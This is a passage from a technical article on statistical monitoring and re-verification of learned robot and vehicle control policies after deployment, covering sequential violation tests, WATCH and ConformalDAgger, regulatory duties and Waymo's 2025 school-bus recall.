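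Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on image classifiers, not on policies. Of the distortions they applied to pictures of handwritten digits, shifting the digit looked the mildest to a human eye, but it was the only one that consistently harmed the classifier. When they added fog to photographs, only the heaviest fog was consistently harmful. A visible change in the input is therefore a poor guide to whether performance has suffered.

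### When nobody sees most of the violations

These tests need to know which runs contained a violation, and often nobody checks. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few checked cases with many that a program has labelled. In its simplest form, their estimate of the violation rate is

program's rate on unchecked runs + (reviewers' rate − program's rate) on checked runs

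Suppose a program flags violations in 2% of 10,000 runs that no one has reviewed. Reviewers watch another 400 runs and find violations in six (1.5%), while the program flags ten of the same 400 (2.5%). The program's rate is 1 percentage point too high on the reviewed runs, so subtracting 1 point from the 2% gives an estimated violation rate of 1%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the limit on false alarms holds even if the program is unreliable. A poor program makes the estimate noisier, so a real rise may take longer to detect. But the reviewed runs must be a fair sample. If reviewers watch only runs that someone complained about, the correction is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image classification, language models and a telecommunications task, so its value for robots is still unknown.

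### Near misses and changed inputs

If each violation could injure someone, waiting for seven of them is unacceptable. Near misses are more frequent and can give an earlier warning.

In the earlier case, the available deceleration varies from stop to stop along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s². At an approach speed of 10 m/s, a violation rate of 1% corresponds to a mean of 8.07 m/s², and a rate of 3% to a mean of 7.89 m/s². The engineers can run the same kind of test on the measured decelerations, multiplying the score after each stop by the height of the 3% curve at the measured value divided by the height of the 1% curve there. With an alarm level of 20, the test detects a change from 1% to 3% in a little over 30 stops on average, and the engineers should expect about one violation during those stops.

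The gain from testing near misses depends on the shape of the curve. If a few crossings ice over while the rest stay the same, the average deceleration barely changes, but the violation rate may rise sharply. Engineers should therefore keep running the violation test alongside the near-miss test.

Watching the inputs can be faster still, but many changes are harmless. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. They start from an existing method that gives each new case a number p, the share of cases so far that look at least as unusual. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Multiplying a running score by, for example, 1.5 − p after each case raises the score when p is small. A very unusual case with p = 0.02 multiplies it by 1.48, and an ordinary one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The average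 multiplier is 1 when nothing has changed, so if an alarm is raised when the score reaches c, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1 in c.

On its own, this method also raises alarms about harmless changes. WATCH adds a second score based only on the inputs. When that score rises, WATCH starts reweighting the old data to match the new inputs, and raises an alarm only if the results still look unusual. In a test on medical spending data, the mix of patients changed harmlessly after the 500th case. The ordinary method raised an alarm, but WATCH did not.

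The two scores also help diagnose the cause. If both rise, the inputs have probably moved too far from the old data to correct for. If only the main score rises, the same inputs now lead to different outcomes, as when the road becomes slippery but the policy observes only speed and distance.

Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas on three datasets, setting both to a false-alarm probability of 1%. WATCH needed between 116 and 190 cases to detect a harmful change, while the other test needed between 537 and 803. WATCH's advantage was smaller when they compared versions that limit only the average time between false alarms, and it disappeared on data about bicycle hire. All of these comparisons used prediction tasks.

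Prinster and colleagues later corrected their main theorem, which had omitted the assumption that new data can depend on earlier events but not on their order. They report that the correction doesn't affect their experiments. For a vehicle, the assumption would fail if brakes still hot from one stop made the next stop longer.

### Asking the expert again

When a policy learned from demonstrations no longer fits its situation, the obvious remedy is to ask for new demonstrations. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) presents ConformalDAgger, an extension of DAgger that determines when to ask.

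The robot keeps an interval around each action it plans, and asks for help when the interval becomes too wide. Whenever it sees the expert's action, it adjusts the width q:

new q = q + (γ/p) × (miss − α)

Here "miss" is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. α is the target miss rate, γ sets the size of the adjustment, and p is the probability of seeing the expert's action at that step. With α = 10% and γ/p = 0.1, a miss widens the interval by 0.09 and a hit narrows it by 0.01, so the width settles when one action in ten misses.

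In a simulated test, a robot had learned to carry a cup to one place, but in a later episode the expert wanted it somewhere else. The expert had been intervening in about 20% of steps. With ConformalDAgger, this rose to about 60% as soon as the goal changed, compared with about 30% for a method that relies on disagreement between several copies of the policy. The extra labels helped the retrained policy match the new goal. ConformalDAgger also requested more help in a test with a real robot arm wiping a whiteboard, when the expert switched from straight strokes to zigzags.

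ConformalDAgger's results for a changed environment are weaker. When Zhao and colleagues moved the robot's starting position, it performed about as well as the older methods. They don't report a test with changed dynamics.

Zhao and colleagues guarantee that, in the long run, the expert's action falls outside the interval at close to the target rate. This does not limit violations, and they acknowledge that real deployments are finite. The interval widens only after the robot has observed the expert disagreeing. On the first wet road, a supervising driver would brake at about 13 m while the policy was still coasting, and the interval would then widen. Without a supervisor, nothing would widen it before the vehicle crossed the line. Once engineers retrain the policy on the new labels, they have a different policy to verify.

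### What to redo after each kind of change

The first response to an alarm or a known change is to return the system to conditions where the evidence still holds, or to stop it. In 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled 3,871 driving systems because they could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. According to NHTSA (2026), the US vehicle safety regulator, the remedy was still under development. In the interim, Waymo changed the scope of its operations. In another recall that year, of 3,791 vehicles, Waymo (2026) used operational changes as the interim remedy.

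Next, the engineers have to work out what has changed. That determines how much of the old evidence they can keep.

| Change | Evidence that survives | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| The environment leaves the declared conditions | The constraint, if it describes the failure set itself; bounds on the policy's actions for inputs already covered; trials, for the old conditions only | Proofs with the new dynamics; trials in the new conditions; alarm thresholds; the distance or time the fallback needs |
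| Engineers retrain the policy | The constraint; the model of the dynamics; the proof of a filter that works with any policy | Bounds on the policy's actions; trials; thresholds for monitors that depend on the policy |
| A new sensor replaces an old one | The constraint; the model of the dynamics; proofs whose error limit covers the new sensor | The sensor's error limit; trials; thresholds for novelty monitors |
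| The constraint changes | The model of the dynamics; bounds on the policy's actions; recordings of old trials | The comparison of reachable states with the new failure set; filter settings; demonstrations, if the old policy no longer complies |

If the braking vehicle moves to a town whose wet roads allow a deceleration of at least 4 m/s², the earlier proof already covers approach speeds up to 7.09 m/s, so the operator only has to enforce that limit.

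After retraining the policy, testers need another 4,603 stops without a violation to support the claim of at most 1 violation in 1,000 stops. Repeating only the tests that the old policy failed can show that a particular fault is gone, but it doesn't give a new bound on the violation rate.

Logged runs sometimes offer a shortcut. If both policies are deterministic and the new one would have chosen exactly the same actions throughout an old run, it would have produced the same run. So, in an unchanged environment,

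P(new policy violates) ≤ P(old policy violates) + P(the two differ at some point in an old run)

If the engineers replay 3,000 old stops and the two policies never differ, the last term is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. They must keep those stops out of the retraining data, or they will overestimate the agreement. The shortcut works for policies with a few discrete actions, but two networks that output a continuous brake pressure will differ slightly at almost every step.

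Engineers set the filter to brake at a reading of 13.5 m, which allowed for a range error of up to 1 m. If they replace the sensor with one whose error is at most 0.5 m, that setting is still safe, but an error of 2 m would require a new setting. With a camera, a different lens may change every image, so engineers can rarely reuse the old trials.

If the constraint changes and the recordings include the distance at which each vehicle stopped, the engineers can score the old trials against the new rule without driving again. On the dry road, the 7 m policy stops 0.75 m before the line, so it would meet a rule of 0.5 m but break a rule of 1 m. A looser constraint needs no new evidence, but a stricter one may need new runs by experts, since the earlier runs followed the old rule.

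After the re-check, the engineers restart the running score at 1. Each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm, so a policy they update every week needs a higher alarm level.

### Legal duties to monitor and re-check

The main laws require monitoring but leave the choice of statistical test to the manufacturer. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and to evaluate whether it still complies. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that was not planned for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

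The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. For road vehicles, the EU's type-approval rules replace most of these duties.

US medical device law has a similar arrangement. Since the end of 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan should describe the planned changes, give a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their effects. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing submission. A plan for an insulin controller might allow retraining on new patients if the new version passes the tests specified in the plan.

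UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping. It requires manufacturers to have processes for monitoring safety-relevant incidents in service and correcting the gaps they find, and to report critical incidents to the approval authority.

The EU's new assessment and the FDA's plan both apply to changes the manufacturer makes. If the roads become more slippery while the software stays the same, the manufacturer has to discover the problem through monitoring. In the US, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall report, and NHTSA can later investigate whether the remedy worked. Both have happened with Waymo's taxis.

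### Waymo's school-bus recall

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Temporal logic can express this kind of rule.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some of its vehicles stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while the bus's signals were still active. The software already included features to keep the vehicle from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the vehicle as blocking the bus and drove it out of the way.

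This counts as a change to the policy in the re-checking table. The feature that caused the trouble was old and had seemed harmless, but the evidence that it was harmless depended on another component that had since changed. A re-check limited to the new prediction method could have missed the fault, since the predictions only became dangerous in combination with the older feature.

The recall report does not state whether Waymo trained any of this software on demonstrations, and neither do NHTSA's later query about the recall or the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The fault Waymo describes is a conflict between two priorities rather than an error in copying demonstrations. The case is therefore evidence about monitoring and re-checking a deployed driving system, but not about how well policies learned from demonstrations keep their constraints.

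Waymo's monitoring found the first known event, on 22 September 2025. In October its engineers identified the cause while analysing a rise in the rate of such events. By then, the regulator, NHTSA, had opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October in response to media reports of a taxi driving around a stopped bus. In a request for information, NHTSA described the taxi coming out of a side street and turning across the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off.

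Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, after what it calls successful validation. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district's bus cameras had recorded 23 violations between the start of the school year and late January 2026, and that a spokesperson said violations had continued after the recall. Sources differ on how many followed the fix. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* gives at least four by January, whereas a letter from the district in Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) gives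 five in November alone. The rollout took 12 days, so part of the difference may depend on when each count starts.

At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo vehicle in Austin that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January, then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past while the stop arms were still out. The fix concerned the software's priorities, so validating it would not have tested whether remote staff gave correct answers, and this fallback needs a separate check.

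The vehicles' perception may also have needed work. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met with the district in December to review the collection of data on different light patterns and conditions.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. It said most of the incidents identified in its investigation happened after 17 November 2025, but gave no numbers. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

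The regulator's statement shows that violations continued after the fix, but the fix may still have greatly reduced them. Only eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout, and almost 51 between then and the query. If violations had continued at the same weekly rate, about 86% of them would have come after the fix. If the actual share was 60%, the weekly rate fell by about three quarters. Even this comparison is rough, because school holidays, the number of vehicles and the effort districts put into reporting also varied over this period.

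A proper test would need the number of times Waymo vehicles met a stopped bus. Waymo says it safely handles thousands of these encounters a week nationwide, but the public counts of violations come mainly from Austin and Atlanta, so dividing violations by encounters would not give a meaningful rate. With local counts of both, the running score could have shown after each encounter whether the rate was still above an agreed limit.

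The timing also makes the cause harder to confirm from outside. The August release roughly coincided with the start of the school year, when encounters with school buses would have risen anyway. Atlanta's schools told Blad of nine violations since May 2025, and the release can't have caused any that came before it.

Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* on 30 November 2026 that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Both this constraint and the one for school buses require the vehicle to stop and then wait for a release, so a re-check organised by type of constraint would have tested them together.
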